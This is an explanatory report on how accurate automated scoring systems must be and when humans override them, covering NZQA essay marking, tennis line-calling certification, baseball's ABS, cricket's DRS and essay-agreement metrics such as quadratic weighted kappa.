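# How accurate automated scoring must be, and when people should override it

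## Automated scoring, its errors and who makes the final decision

Automated scoring is the use of a computer to give a performance a mark, rank or ruling. Tennis tournaments use it to call balls in or out, examination bodies use it to mark essays, and employers use it to rank job applicants. The International Gymnastics Federation ran a computerised judging system on every apparatus at its 2023 world championships, according to Communications of the ACM. The computer's score is final in some of these settings, while in others a person can replace it, or a person scores first and the computer is used afterwards.

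An essay from New Zealand shows most of the difficulties of automated scoring. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) tests students' literacy partly by asking them for two pieces of writing, and in the first test round of 2026 a machine did the operational marking. Each piece gets four marks between 0 and 4, one of them for accuracy in grammar, spelling and punctuation. The machine gives this essay a 2 for accuracy, and an expert marker who hasn't seen the machine's mark gives it a 3. Such disagreements are common. In *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, Dong and Darr (2026) counted 1,265 essays with this pair of marks among the 8,686 that experts also marked for one of the four tasks, about one in seven, and another 1,014 where the machine gave a 3 and the expert a 2.

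The 3 is one person's reading, and another expert might well have given a 2, so the machine's mark is not necessarily wrong. Rounding also makes that mark look more definite than it is. The system produces scores with two decimal places, which Dong and Darr rounded to whole numbers for this comparison. Its median score for accuracy on this task was 2.45, only 0.05 below the point where a score rounds up to 3. Whether the student has a grievance depends on what counts as the right mark, whether the missing point took her below a pass mark, and whose mark went on her record. Dong and Darr report how often the two marks differed, but not which one was recorded.

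### Two kinds of right answer

People decide whether a score is right by checking it against a reference standard, which in some fields is a physical measurement. Tennis certifies its line-calling systems under the Electronic Line Calling Authorisation Body's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026). Under these rules, testers typically fire balls at a line from a cannon, film each bounce with calibrated high-speed cameras and measure its position to the nearest millimetre. A tennis ball flattens and slides as it lands, and the mark it leaves on clay can be larger than the area it touched, so somebody had to decide what to measure. Once that is settled, the result does not depend on who takes the measurement.

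The standard for scoring an essay is the judgement of expert raters, and examination bodies set that standard in different ways. IELTS, the English-language test, recommends comparing automated marks with a "gold standard" that certified examiners establish by marking the same responses at least twice. Other bodies use the most senior examiner's mark as the definitive one. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, points out that such a mark is not objectively correct, because several marks may be legitimate for the same answer. Williamson therefore prefers to speak of a marker's "agreement" with the senior examiner in these cases, and to keep "accuracy" for tasks with an objectively correct mark. Researchers often report agreement as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large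 differences more than small ones.

JCGM's *measurement error*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, defines an error as a measured value minus a reference value. The error is known if the reference has negligible uncertainty or is fixed by convention, and unknown if the reference is a supposed true value. A tester with a film of the bounce knows the error. An exam board that treats its chief examiner's mark as definitive can also compute an error, but only because it has adopted that mark by convention. Nobody knows how far the chief examiner's mark, or the mark being compared with it, is from what the essay deserved, if there is such a thing.

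### What a figure like 95% leaves out

If a vendor advertises a scoring system as 95% accurate, a buyer cannot do much with that number without knowing what the vendor compared to get it, which cases it used, and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

The New Zealand machine matched the expert exactly on 79.6% of individual marks and came within one point on 99.8%. When Dong and Darr added the four marks into a total out of 16, the machine matched the expert's total on 40.1% of scripts and came within a point on 84.5%. A vendor could truthfully report any of these four figures. The highest, 99.8%, is the least informative because experts gave most essays a 2 or a 3, which makes it hard to miss by more than a point. On Dong and Darr's counts for accuracy in the first task, a machine that ignored the writing and gave every essay a 3 would have come within a point of the expert 95% of the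 time.

The mix of cases can change the accuracy figure just as much. Tennis's middle grade of certification requires 95% correct calls on balls that land between 25 and 100 millimetres from the edge of the line, but only 80% on balls closer than that. A system that just met both targets would score 90.5% on a test with three close balls in ten, and 87.5% on a test with five in ten. It would score much higher in a match, where most balls land nowhere near a line. The New Zealand figures also depend on which cases were included. Experts marked about 30% of all scripts: scripts the machine had flagged as doubtful, some with very low or very high marks, and many near the pass threshold. Dong and Darr warn against reading the results as estimates for every student's essay, and they recommend adding a random sample.

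An accuracy percentage doesn't show which kind of error a machine makes or how much harm each kind does. Suppose two machines each pass or fail 1,000 candidates and get 50 wrong, but one passes 50 people who should fail and the other fails 50 who should pass. Both are 95% accurate. An airline examining pilots would much rather have the second machine, while a student who needs a literacy certificate would dread it. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), a guide to judging whether items meet a requirement, calls the risk of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Industrial inspectors can choose their acceptance limits to balance the two. Moving a limit changes who bears the errors but not how well the instrument measures.

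### From a wrong measurement to a wrong ruling

A measurement error is the gap between the value a system records and the true value. A decision error is a wrong ruling, such as "in" for a ball that was out or "fail" for a candidate who should pass. Measurement errors often don't lead to decision errors. If a camera system places every ball 3 millimetres too far in, it will wrongly rule that a ball 2 millimetres out was in, but it will still make the right call on a ball 40 millimetres out.

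Boundary cases are those so close to a line or pass mark that a small measurement error changes the ruling. If a system's measurement errors are small, nearly all its wrong decisions occur in these cases. Two examinations could therefore use the same machine, with the same spread of errors, and produce very different numbers of wrong results because one has more students near the pass mark. In New Zealand, machine and expert scores typically differed by about 1.2 points on the 16-point total. A difference of that size could decide the result for a student one point above the threshold but would not matter for a student well clear of it.

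Errors also differ in direction. Random errors go both ways, while systematic errors repeatedly go the same way. The New Zealand marks contain some of each. For accuracy on the first task, the machine scored some essays lower than the experts did and others higher, but these differences nearly cancelled out, leaving its average only 0.02 below theirs. Its average total score was 10.57 against the experts' 10.86, and it averaged lower than they did on all four tasks. A systematic error can also affect only one type of performance. ETS, the American testing organisation, found that its e-rater program gave AI-generated essays higher scores than human raters did. If such essays are rare, these higher scores will barely change the overall average.

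Random errors cancel out across many students, which helps the examination board more than the individual student, who sits the test once. Williamson cites an observation by the assessment researcher Paul Newton that parents and students still tolerate unreliable marking better than biased marking, because a random error shows neither prejudice nor partiality. A harsh human examiner marks only a share of the scripts, and another examiner's leniency may offset the harshness, whereas a machine that marks too low does so for everybody it marks. However, an administrator who has measured a uniform bias can correct for it, which is much harder with random error. Machines can make random errors too. Williamson notes that systems built on generative language models may not give the same response the same mark every time.

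Automated systems sometimes give no ruling, and people can easily mistake that silence for one. *From bad calls to system errors* (Kwon, 2026) discusses a 2020 football match between Aston Villa and Sheffield United in which the goal-line system failed to signal a goal because something had blocked its cameras' view. A goal-line system gives no signal when it correctly finds no goal, but also when it can't track the ball. Live line-calling systems in tennis announce only the balls that are out, so a ball that the system never detected appears to be in.

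The Electronic Line Calling Authorisation Body distinguishes missed calls, where the system does not detect a bounce, from incorrect calls, where it detects the bounce but gets the call wrong. It also lists accuracy and reliability as separate requirements, with reliability meaning that the system works for long periods without a fault. An accuracy figure that covers only the rulings a system gave excludes missed calls.

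### Who has the last word

When automated scoring is used in practice, somebody has to decide whether the machine's mark or the expert's mark counts. There are four main ways to arrange this.

Automated scoring can be used without a person making the final decision. Communications of the ACM reported that the 2020 US Open held matches without line judges on all but two of the main courts.

An automated system can set the score while a person keeps the power to override it. New Zealand's essay marking comes close to this arrangement. In a review by the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (2026), the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) describes safeguards that identify problem essays so that the agency can consider them for human marking.

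In machine review, a person decides first and the machine can then overturn the decision. Under Tennis Canada's *Review Electronic Line Calling Procedures for Players* (2026), players at the outdoor junior nationals may request any number of reviews, the machine's answer is final, and the original call stands if the machine cannot produce an answer.

Another approach is to use AI only to advise human assessors. *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, from the English awarding body NCFE, lets assessors use AI tools but holds them fully accountable for the marks they give.

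Some designs don't fit neatly into one category. Williamson describes schemes that average a human mark with a machine mark, so neither is final, and schemes in which the machine marks in parallel and the script goes to another person if the two marks differ widely. Football's video assistant referee is also hard to classify. Kwon treats it as decision support because the referee on the field keeps the final authority, but the decision also depends on replay operators and a review protocol. Some authorities prohibit certain designs. As of January 2026, Ofqual's rules did not allow AI to be the sole means of determining a student's mark in the qualifications it regulates.

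How accurate the machine must be depends on its role. When it decides alone, every wrong decision it makes affects a contestant. When it only advises a person, the final errors are the machine's errors that the person accepts, plus any the person makes unaided. When it reviews rulings, its errors affect only those that someone asks it to check, although these are likely to include many borderline cases. The same machine could therefore be accurate enough to review rulings but not to make them alone.

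### Overrides and things that resemble them

A human override happens when a person replaces the system's score or ruling with another one that counts. An examiner who reads the New Zealand essay and gives it a 3 has overridden the system only if the 3 replaces the 2 on the student's record. Otherwise, the 3 is only a second rating. Second ratings are common, and they are usually meant to measure raters, not to correct scores. According to Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency*, American state testing programmes typically score 10–20% of written answers twice to report how well raters agree.

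A referral happens earlier, when a rule or the system itself marks the essay as doubtful and sends it to a person, who may leave the score of 2 unchanged. An appeal happens later, when the student has the result and asks for a fresh examination of the work. In England, a person marks the script first, and students can request a second human review. If AI had marked the script, that review would be the first by a person. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reported that Ofqual's head told MPs the present system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

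A challenge is a contestant's immediate request to have a ruling checked. The number of challenges is usually limited, as in baseball's system for balls and strikes, though the Canadian juniors have unlimited reviews. The contestant who challenges does not decide the outcome. In tennis the check is automated, so a successful challenge replaces a human ruling with an automated one, which is the reverse of a human override. When a point is replayed, nobody corrects the ruling. If a malfunction forces the replay, tennis officials record it as a system fault, and the players play the point again without anyone deciding who should have won it the first time.

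How often reviewers overturn a machine's rulings can differ from how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a machine makes 100 pass-or-fail rulings, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. The reviewer reverses 15 of the wrong rulings and, by mistake, 4 of the 80 right ones. The correction rate, the share of wrong rulings that the reviewer corrects, is 75%. The false-override rate, the share of right rulings that the reviewer makes wrong, is 5%. Nine rulings are now wrong, 5 that the reviewer missed and 4 that the reviewer wrongly reversed. The overturn rate, the share of checked rulings that the reviewer changes, is 19%. It is close to the machine's error rate of 20% only by coincidence. If the reviewer had checked only doubtful cases, the overturn rate would probably have been much higher, even though the machine was no less accurate.

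Anyone who runs an automated scoring system must therefore decide how accurate the machine has to be, against which standard and on which cases, to justify removing the human reviewer. If the reviewer stays, they must also work out how much the review adds, after accounting for the correct scores that the reviewer makes wrong and the time and money spent on checking.

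## Error limits where the right answer can be measured

Tennis sets numerical accuracy requirements for electronic line-calling systems. The Electronic Line Calling Authorisation Body certifies systems as Gold, Silver or Bronze, and its January 2026 procedures give separate limits for each grade. According to *New classification tiers for electronic line calling systems* (2025), the International Tennis Federation (ITF) intends Gold systems for elite events such as the Grand Slams, Silver for the second tier of international tournaments and Bronze for national competitions. The limits also depend on whether a system is used for review or live calling. A review system rules only when someone requests a challenge, while a live system rules on every bounce, according to the ITF's *Classified ELC Systems*.

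| Requirement | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calls within 25 mm of the line's outer edge | 100%, with a 5 mm tolerance | 80% | 75% on long lines, 65% on cross lines |
| Correct calls 25–100 mm from the edge | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Average measurement error on any one line | 5 mm at most | No limit | No limit |
| Largest single measurement error | 10 mm | No limit | No limit |
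| Missed or wrong calls, review system | 1 in 120 hours | 1 in 12 hours | 1 in 9 hours |
| Missed or wrong calls, live system | 1 in 12 hours | 1 in 6 hours | 1 in 4 hours |
| Average time between breakdowns | At least 80 hours | At least 80 hours | At least 80 hours |
| Time to restore a live system | 5 minutes, using a backup | 10 minutes, by a reset | No limit |

The 5 mm tolerance makes Gold's 100% less strict than it looks. The sociologists Collins and Evans, in *You cannot be serious!* (2008), found an earlier version of this rule so confusing that they asked the ITF to explain it. The ITF replied that a system may make the wrong call on a ball within 5 mm of the edge if its measurement is no more than 10 mm off. If a ball lands 4 mm out, a system that measures it as 2 mm in is 6 mm off, which is acceptable. A system that measures it as 8 mm in makes the same wrong call but fails because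 it is 12 mm off.

Silver and Bronze systems have no limit in millimetres, but their required percentages imply one. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution and the close test balls land evenly on both sides of the edge, a system with an average error of about 10 mm would just reach Silver's 80%. An average error of about 25 mm would be good enough for the 65% that Bronze requires on cross lines (the baselines and service lines). Tossing a coin would get 50%. Bronze systems probably get more leeway on these lines because the ball usually crosses them head-on. Collins and Evans expected a tracking system's errors to be largest in the direction a fast ball is travelling.

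### From the ball cannon to the tournament

A vendor that wants Gold certification first submits a description and a video of its system, and the ITF checks that the product complies with the rules of tennis. Testers then measure the system's accuracy on a real court, using at least ten balls at each of five or more places, all landing within 100 mm of the line's edge. The vendor must also supply players who can hit close to the lines and act out any situation the testers request.

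The next stage is two or three days of matches, then three or four days of a real tournament in "shadow", where the system runs in the background while officials make the calls. Officials use it to decide points only after that, in a live tournament where a system that makes live calls still has line umpires and a review system as backup. Testers repeat the accuracy test before the match play and before the shadow tournament, and they use at least two venues in case the system works well only where its makers first set it up. Silver and Bronze candidates go through a shorter process. In February 2026, the ITF's *PlayReplay Electronic Line Calling system gets real-time silver status* (2026) announced the first Silver system approved for live calls. Its approval covers hard courts, since only Gold systems can apply for grass and clay.

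A cannon can repeat almost the same shot many times, which makes it good for measuring small errors, but only real matches can test the system when four doubles players may block the cameras' view of the ball. Finding rare errors in matches is slow. For a live system, auditors start with two matches and compare the vendor's record of every bounce with video. A Gold system passes if they find no missed or incorrect calls and fails if they find two. If they find one, they check two more matches, which must have no errors.

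This audit would often miss a system that breaks the hourly limit. If matches last two hours and errors occur at random, a live Gold system making twice the permitted number of errors would pass about 69% of the time. Repeated audits would eventually catch it, but a single pass is weak evidence that a system makes only one error in 12 hours. The Authorisation Body warns that its certification applies to the places and conditions of the tests, and strongly recommends that tournaments check a system where they intend to use it.

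### The accuracy score

Officials can check a certified system again before a tournament. The vendor fires ten balls at each of three places on the court, and a high-speed camera supplies the true positions. For Gold systems, the official then calculates an accuracy score:

(average discrepancy in mm + shots more than 10 mm off + wrong decisions) / √n × 10

Here n is the number of shots, and wrong decisions on balls within the 5 mm tolerance don't count. A system passes if its score is below 10. Suppose a system is off by 3 mm on average over 30 shots, with one shot more than 10 mm off and no wrong decisions. Its score is (3 + 1 + 0) / √30 × 10 = 7.3, so it passes. A system that is off by 4 mm on average, with one shot more than 10 mm off and one wrong decision, scores (4 + 1 + 1) / √30 × 10 = 11.0. The official then has to test a fourth place with 10 to 15 more shots, and the system fails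 if its score is still 10 or above.

The system that scored 7.3 had a shot more than 10 mm off, which the certification limits do not permit, so this check is more lenient than the standard it is supposed to enforce. Adding shots can also lower a system's score even if its average discrepancy stays the same. If the system that scored 11.0 makes no more mistakes in ten extra shots and its average discrepancy stays at 4 mm, its score falls to 9.5 and it passes. It is reasonable for the extra shots to reduce the penalty for mistakes, since two in 40 shots is a better record than two in 30, but it makes little sense for them to reduce the penalty for the average discrepancy, because measuring a system more often does not make it more accurate.

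The shots in this check normally travel at 80 to 120 km/h, while Collins and Evans put the fastest serves at about 240 km/h (150 mph). A good score therefore shows little about how well the system tracks the fastest balls in a match.

### Fault points and strikes

During the tournament, an official logs each malfunction and gives it penalty points. Awarding a point to the wrong player adds 50. An outage that stops play adds 20 if it lasts up to 15 minutes, 30 if it lasts up to half an hour, and 100 for every further 15 minutes. A missing call adds 10 if the chair umpire has to step in. PBS's *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (2025) reports that calls went missing at Wimbledon in 2025 because someone had switched the system off by mistake. Smaller faults, such as a frozen screen that doesn't interrupt play, add 2.5 points or less.

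A Gold system may collect two penalty points per match, and a Silver system five. Each point awarded to the wrong player adds 50 penalty points. Over 64 matches, a Gold system is allowed 128 penalty points, enough for two such mistakes, and a Silver system is allowed 320, enough for six. The count includes only faults that somebody notices. If the system calls a ball in that was 2 mm out, the official has no way of knowing, so the log doesn't record the error.

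A vendor whose system exceeds its allowance, or fails an accuracy check or an audit, gets written notice and has two weeks to show that the cause was outside the vendor's control. If it can't, the system receives a strike. A system can receive only one strike per tournament, and three active strikes suspend its certification immediately. The Electronic Line Calling Authorisation Body can also suspend a system without strikes if it finds the system wholly unfit for use, or if the system has gone 18 months without a monitoring check.

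A strike stops being active once the vendor proves that it has fixed the problem, and comes off at once if the vendor does so within the two weeks. A vendor that repairs every fault quickly could therefore fail at one tournament after another without losing its certificate. This rule gives vendors a good reason to repair faults, but it does little for the players at the tournaments where the faults occurred. Even suspension does not automatically remove a system from tennis, since each tournament organiser decides which systems are eligible.

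### Why live systems may make more mistakes per hour

A live Gold system is allowed ten times as many missed or wrong calls per hour as a Gold review system, even though it makes the original ruling on every ball and may have no line judges as backup. This is probably because a live system makes far more calls.

The size of this effect depends on how often players challenge. Suppose a match has 300 bounces and four challenges an hour. A live Gold system at its limit would then make one error in 3,600 rulings, and a Gold review system one in 480. For Silver the figures would be one in 1,800 and one in 48, and for Bronze one in 1,200 and one in 36. On these assumptions, live systems are allowed more errors per hour only because they make more calls, and their limit per call is stricter. Their calls are also much easier on average, since most bounces are nowhere near a line and most challenged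 balls are close to one.

The number of calls can't fully explain the difference, though. A live system is allowed ten times as many errors per hour as a review system at Gold level, twice as many at Silver and just over twice as many at Bronze, yet a match has the same number of bounces whichever system is used. The Authorisation Body doesn't explain why the limits differ. One reason may be time, since a live Gold system has about 0.15 seconds to call a ball out, while a Gold review system has an average of 10 seconds to produce its replay. The authorities may also want to be especially sure of a review because players ask for one to correct a mistake.

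The hourly limits also seem to contradict the accuracy limits. If two of the four balls challenged each hour land within 25 mm of the edge, a Bronze review system could meet its accuracy targets and still get 25–35% of these close calls wrong. That is about five errors in nine hours, but the hourly limit allows only one in that time. Auditors avoid the contradiction by recording a call as incorrect only when it was clearly wrong, and they could hardly do otherwise with video from one end of the court. The hourly limits are therefore useful for detecting gross failures, but they provide almost no information about accuracy on close calls.

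### How uncertain a close call is

A tracking system calculates where the ball touched the court. According to Hawk-Eye's *Electronic Line Calling Technology*, software finds the centre of the ball in the images from up to ten cameras and combines these into a three-dimensional position for each frame. It then fits a path through the positions and uses the path to calculate the area that the ball touched. The stadium screen shows a drawing of this calculated area, with a sharp edge no matter how uncertain the calculation was.

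Collins and Evans worked out what a mean error of 3.6 mm, the figure on Hawk-Eye's website, would imply. If the errors are normally distributed and centred on zero, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the mean error, or 4.5 mm. When a ball lands 2 mm out, the system wrongly calls it in if it places the ball more than 2 mm too far in. An error in that direction of more than 2 mm, or 0.44 standard deviations, happens about 33% of the time. For a ball 10 mm out, the error has to exceed 2.2 standard deviations, which happens about 1% of the time.

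Hawk-Eye has also reported smaller errors. It gives a mean of 2.6 mm for ITF tests in 2006, and Tennisnerd's *New electronic line calling at Wimbledon* (2025) puts the company's latest figure at 2.2 mm. If that figure is also a mean, the chances of a wrong call change as follows.

| True position of the ball | Called in, mean error 3.6 mm | Called in, mean error 2.2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm out | 41% | 36% |
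| 2 mm out | 33% | 23% |
| 5 mm out | 13% | 3% |
| 10 mm out | 1% | 0.01% |

Better cameras greatly reduce mistakes on balls that are 5 or 10 mm out, but they barely help with a ball that is 1 mm out. Every measuring system has some distance below which its calls are close to random, and improving the system only shortens that distance.

The real errors may not follow a bell curve, and very large ones may be rarer than the curve predicts. On that curve, a system with a mean error of 3.6 mm would have only about a 7% chance of keeping all of 100 test shots within the 10 mm Gold limit. With a mean error of 2.6 mm, the chance would be about 80%. A system that passes such a test probably has a mean error below 3.6 mm or fewer extreme errors than the curve predicts, so the 1% figure for a ball 10 mm out is probably too high. The test provides less evidence about the closest balls. The ITF told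 Collins and Evans that a full evaluation normally used 100 to 120 shots, of which around 10% landed within 5 mm of the line. The system could call any of these dozen or so balls wrongly and still be within the tolerance.

In the best-known example, from the 2007 Wimbledon final, officials called a shot by Rafael Nadal out, Nadal challenged, and Hawk-Eye ruled it in by 1 mm. Roger Federer asked the umpire to turn the machine off. Based on the 3.6 mm figure, and assuming balls are equally likely to land anywhere near the edge, there was about a 41% chance the ball was out. The company admitted in its own analysis that it could not prove conclusively that the ball was in.

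### Defining the strike zone

Collins and Evans doubted that "in by one millimetre" means anything at Wimbledon, because paint on grass has no edge that sharp and a tennis ball is furry. Tennis players can mostly ignore this problem, since everybody can see roughly where the line is. Baseball's strike zone has no painted line. A pitch the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if it passes through this zone, which the rulebook describes as a space above home plate between the batter's knees and the middle of the torso. Umpires judged that space by eye for more than a century. In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB) let players challenge umpires' calls using its Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS), which needs exact boundaries for the zone.

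According to Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, the top of the strike zone is at 53.5% of the batter's height without cleats, the bottom is at 27%, and the system measures the pitch's location as it crosses the middle of the plate. For a batter who is six feet tall, the zone runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground.

Each part of this definition changes some calls. CBS Sports' *How does MLB's ball-strike challenge system work?* explains that MLB tested a three-dimensional zone before it settled on a flat one. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* places the flat zone at the middle of the plate, 8.5 inches from the front and the back. A curveball falling at an angle of 8 degrees drops about 1.2 inches over that distance, so it could cross the front of the plate inside the zone and be too low by the middle. That pitch is a strike in a three-dimensional zone but a ball under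 ABS, and even a perfect camera could not settle which call is right.

The batter's height matters just as much. Newsday reported that MLB planned to measure players between 10 a.m. and noon, because people get shorter as the day goes on, and to have the Southwest Research Institute verify the data. A one-inch mistake in a batter's height moves the top of the zone by more than half an inch, while MLB puts the tracking system's own margin of error at about a sixth of an inch, according to Defector. A careless height measurement could therefore cause a larger error than the tracking system, and it would affect every pitch near the top of that batter's zone in the same direction. MLB measures players standing up straight, so crouching doesn't shrink a batter's zone.

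MLB chose these percentages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that officials lowered the automated zone during minor-league testing because players said it was taller than they expected. After that change, some high pitches that had been strikes became balls, although the system measured them no differently. The definition of the zone also affects umpires' ratings. UmpScorecards used to penalise umpires only for near-certain errors because the zone was uncertain, but in 2026 it adopted the exact ABS zone. An umpire who made the same calls on the same pitches could therefore get a worse rating in 2026 than before.

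Baseball's automated ball-strike system (ABS) makes no allowance for its own margin of error, so it will reverse an umpire's call even when the pitch is closer to the edge of the strike zone than the cameras can reliably measure. In 2026, it overturned just over half of the calls that players challenged.

### Letting the umpire's ruling stand

Cricket uses similar cameras, but their results do not always overrule the umpire. For a batter to be out "leg before wicket" (lbw), the ball must hit the batter's body, usually the leg pads, when it would otherwise have hit the wicket, the three upright stumps behind. Several other conditions apply, but this one is the hardest to judge because the batter's body interrupts the ball's path, and the system has to predict the rest. Hawk-Eye's founder Paul Hawkins, whom Collins and Evans quote, said that the prediction was accurate to within 5 mm in most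 cases, and to within 20 mm when the ball had travelled only a short way after bouncing.

Under the ICC's *Men's Test Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS)*, rules from the International Cricket Council, a player can ask for a review of the umpire's decision. The system then gives one of three answers about the wicket:

- "Hitting" means that the centre of the ball would have passed inside the wicket zone.
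- "Umpire's call" means that the ball would have hit the wicket, but with its centre outside the zone.
- "Missing" means that no part of the ball would have hit.

The review can overturn a "not out" decision only if the answer is "hitting", and an "out" decision only if it is "missing". If the answer is "umpire's call", the umpire's decision stands and the team does not lose one of its limited reviews. A similar rule covers the point where the ball struck the batter. To allow for long predictions, the ICC also lets a "not out" decision stand if the ball hit the batter 3 metres or more from the stumps, even when the system predicts a clear hit.

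Anil Kumble, who chaired the ICC's cricket committee, defended umpire's call when the committee kept it in 2021. He said that reviews were there to correct clear errors while preserving the umpire's role, and that the technology involved some prediction (ESPNcricinfo, *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS*). Harry Collins, in an article from Cardiff University, praised cricket for recognising that tracking has a region of uncertainty. In a 2010 paper, summarised in Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*, he also argued that justice in sport is not the same as accuracy. On that view, a sport should use technology sparingly, and an umpire's reasonable decision on a very close ball does not need correcting.

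However, uncertainty alone can't justify the band that cricket uses. The band is as wide as the ball's radius, about 36 mm, which is far more than the error that Hawkins described. It also covers only predicted hits, although a prediction that the ball would just miss the stumps is about as uncertain as one that it would just clip them. If the system shows the ball missing by a millimetre, the umpire's "out" decision is reversed.

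The ICC has also moved the band. ESPNcricinfo reported that it widened the wicket zone in 2016. The Hindu's *What changes has the ICC made* reported that it raised the top of the zone in 2021 from below the bails, the small pieces of wood on the stumps, to the top of the stumps. Both changes made it easier to overturn a "not out" decision. The band makes more sense as a rule about how clear an umpire's mistake must be before a machine may correct it.

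Hawkins thinks sports should not publicize any uncertainty in their rulings. He told IEEE Spectrum that nobody would want a trophy recording a 99.76% certainty that Federer had won. Consistency is a better argument for accepting the machine's ruling. Under umpire's call, two batters can face identical balls and get identical predictions, but only one is given out because their umpires judged the balls differently. A final machine ruling applies the same test to both, and if its errors are random, neither side can expect to benefit from them.

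Letting the machine's call stand produces fewer wrong rulings whenever the machine is right more often than the person. A tennis system with a mean error of 3.6 mm is right only 67% of the time about a ball 2 mm out, but a line judge would be more accurate only if they were right more than 67% of the time on the same ball, at full speed. Hawk-Eye has published high-speed images to show that people tend to call balls out when they were in, because a ball can touch the line, skid and leave the ground well beyond it. Deferring to line judges on close balls would restore that bias. Collins and Evans would accept this, because they think machines should remove people's random errors but reproduce their systematic ones, so that the game stays the same. That is a defensible preference about what tennis should be like, but it does not make the calls more accurate.

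Tennis tournaments that no longer use line judges couldn't copy cricket, because there is no earlier human ruling to let stand. They could give the hitter the benefit of the doubt and call a ball out only when the system is 95% sure. With a mean error of 3.6 mm, the system would have to measure the ball at least 7.4 mm out. It would then wrongly call a ball that just touched the line "out" only 5% of the time, but it would call a ball 5 mm out "in" about 70% of the time, up from 13% without that margin. Collins and Evans also suggested replaying the point when the system is too unsure, which would avoid a doubtful ruling but take the point away from whoever had won it.

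## Agreement with human raters where the right answer is a judgement

Nobody can measure an essay's quality directly, so an exam board has to compare a machine's marks with those of human raters, who disagree with each other. The board must decide how much agreement is enough, given that even a perfect machine couldn't agree with all of them.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a human and a machine each mark the same ten essays on a scale from 1 to 4.

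| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Machine | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays on which the two marks match. Here it is seven out of ten, or 70%. Exact agreement doesn't measure how far apart the marks are on the other three essays.

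The standardised mean difference (SMD) shows whether the machine gives higher or lower marks than the human on average. It is the machine's average mark minus the human's, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the marks spread. Here the machine's average is 2.6, the human's is 2.5, and the standard deviation pooled across both sets of marks is 0.92, so the SMD is 0.1 / 0.92 = 0.11. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a machine that assigned marks at random could still have an SMD of zero.

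Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) takes more work. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, give the general formula for kappa as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the agreement that two raters reach and Pₑ is the agreement they would reach by chance. The quadratic version gives partial credit for near misses. If there are n possible marks, a pair of marks i and j earns

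w = 1 − ((i − j) / (n − 1))²

With four possible marks, identical marks get a credit of 1, marks one point apart get 8/9, marks two points apart get 5/9, and a 1 paired with a 4 gets 0. Pₒ is the average credit over the ten essays. Seven pairs get 1 and three get 8/9, so Pₒ is 0.9667. Pₑ is the average credit expected from randomly reassigning the machine's marks among the essays. It equals the average over all 100 pairings of a human mark with a machine mark, which is 0.8111. QWK is therefore (0.9667 − 0.8111) / (1 − 0.8111) = 0.82.

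A shorter calculation gives the same answer. The average squared difference is 0.30 between the two marks for the same essay and 1.70 over all 100 pairs. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.30 / 1.70 = 0.82. Because the differences are squared, a two-point difference on one essay adds as much to the 0.30 as one-point differences on each of four essays.

### The usual acceptance rules

Testing organisations usually take their limits from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), whose first author is not the Williamson who wrote the Ofqual paper. A machine passes if:

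- its QWK with human marks is at least 0.70;
- that QWK is no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters;
- its SMD is no more than 0.15 in either direction.

The machine in the table has a QWK of 0.82 and an SMD of 0.11, so it would pass unless two human raters agreed with each other at a QWK above 0.92 on the same essays.

The figure of 0.70 is partly a convention, but at that correlation one set of marks accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.70² = 0.49). The limit on the drop from human agreement catches a machine that reaches 0.70 on essays that people mark much more consistently. The SMD limit is necessary because QWK is poor at detecting uniform harshness. If a machine marks everybody 0.15 standard deviations too low, its QWK falls by only about 1%.

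Williamson, Xi and Breyer wrote these guidelines for machines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. They treated agreement as one of five kinds of evidence. The others are whether the system suits the purpose of the test, whether its scores relate to independent measures, whether the scores are consistent across different tasks and test forms, and how they affect candidates and groups of candidates. A board that cites only the 0.70 limit to justify machine-only marking is therefore applying a rule meant for a second marker to a sole marker, and leaving out the other four kinds of evidence.

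In *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, Zhang (2013), a researcher at ETS, set extra conditions for machine-only marking in high-stakes tests. The system's workings should be reasonably transparent, the test's owner should collect broad evidence of validity early, and quality control should catch aberrant marking before results are reported. Zhang thought no essay-scoring system was mature enough yet. At the time, ETS let its e-rater program mark alone only in a practice version of its TOEFL English test. In the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, ETS used e-rater's mark only to check whether one human mark was enough.

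### Why the same marking can pass or fail

QWK depends on the essays as well as the marking. In an example from Doewes and colleagues, one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 2, 1 and 3. The QWK is 0.50. If both raters had given the third essay a 4, the QWK would be 0.79. They would still disagree about the first two essays by the same amount, but the essay they agree on would be further in score from the others. The same machine will therefore tend to get a higher QWK in a year group with a wide range of ability than in one where everybody writes about equally well.

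Two raters can agree on nearly every essay and still have a low QWK. Doewes and colleagues describe 1,000 essays, almost all of which get a 9 from both raters, with a QWK of only 0.49. They put exact agreement at 99.8%, but four of the pairs they list differ, so it should be 99.6%. The low QWK is less absurd than it looks, because somebody who gave every essay a 9 without reading it would have matched the first rater just as often as the second rater did. The example is a good reason not to rely on exact agreement when marks bunch together, and equally not to reject a machine on QWK alone.

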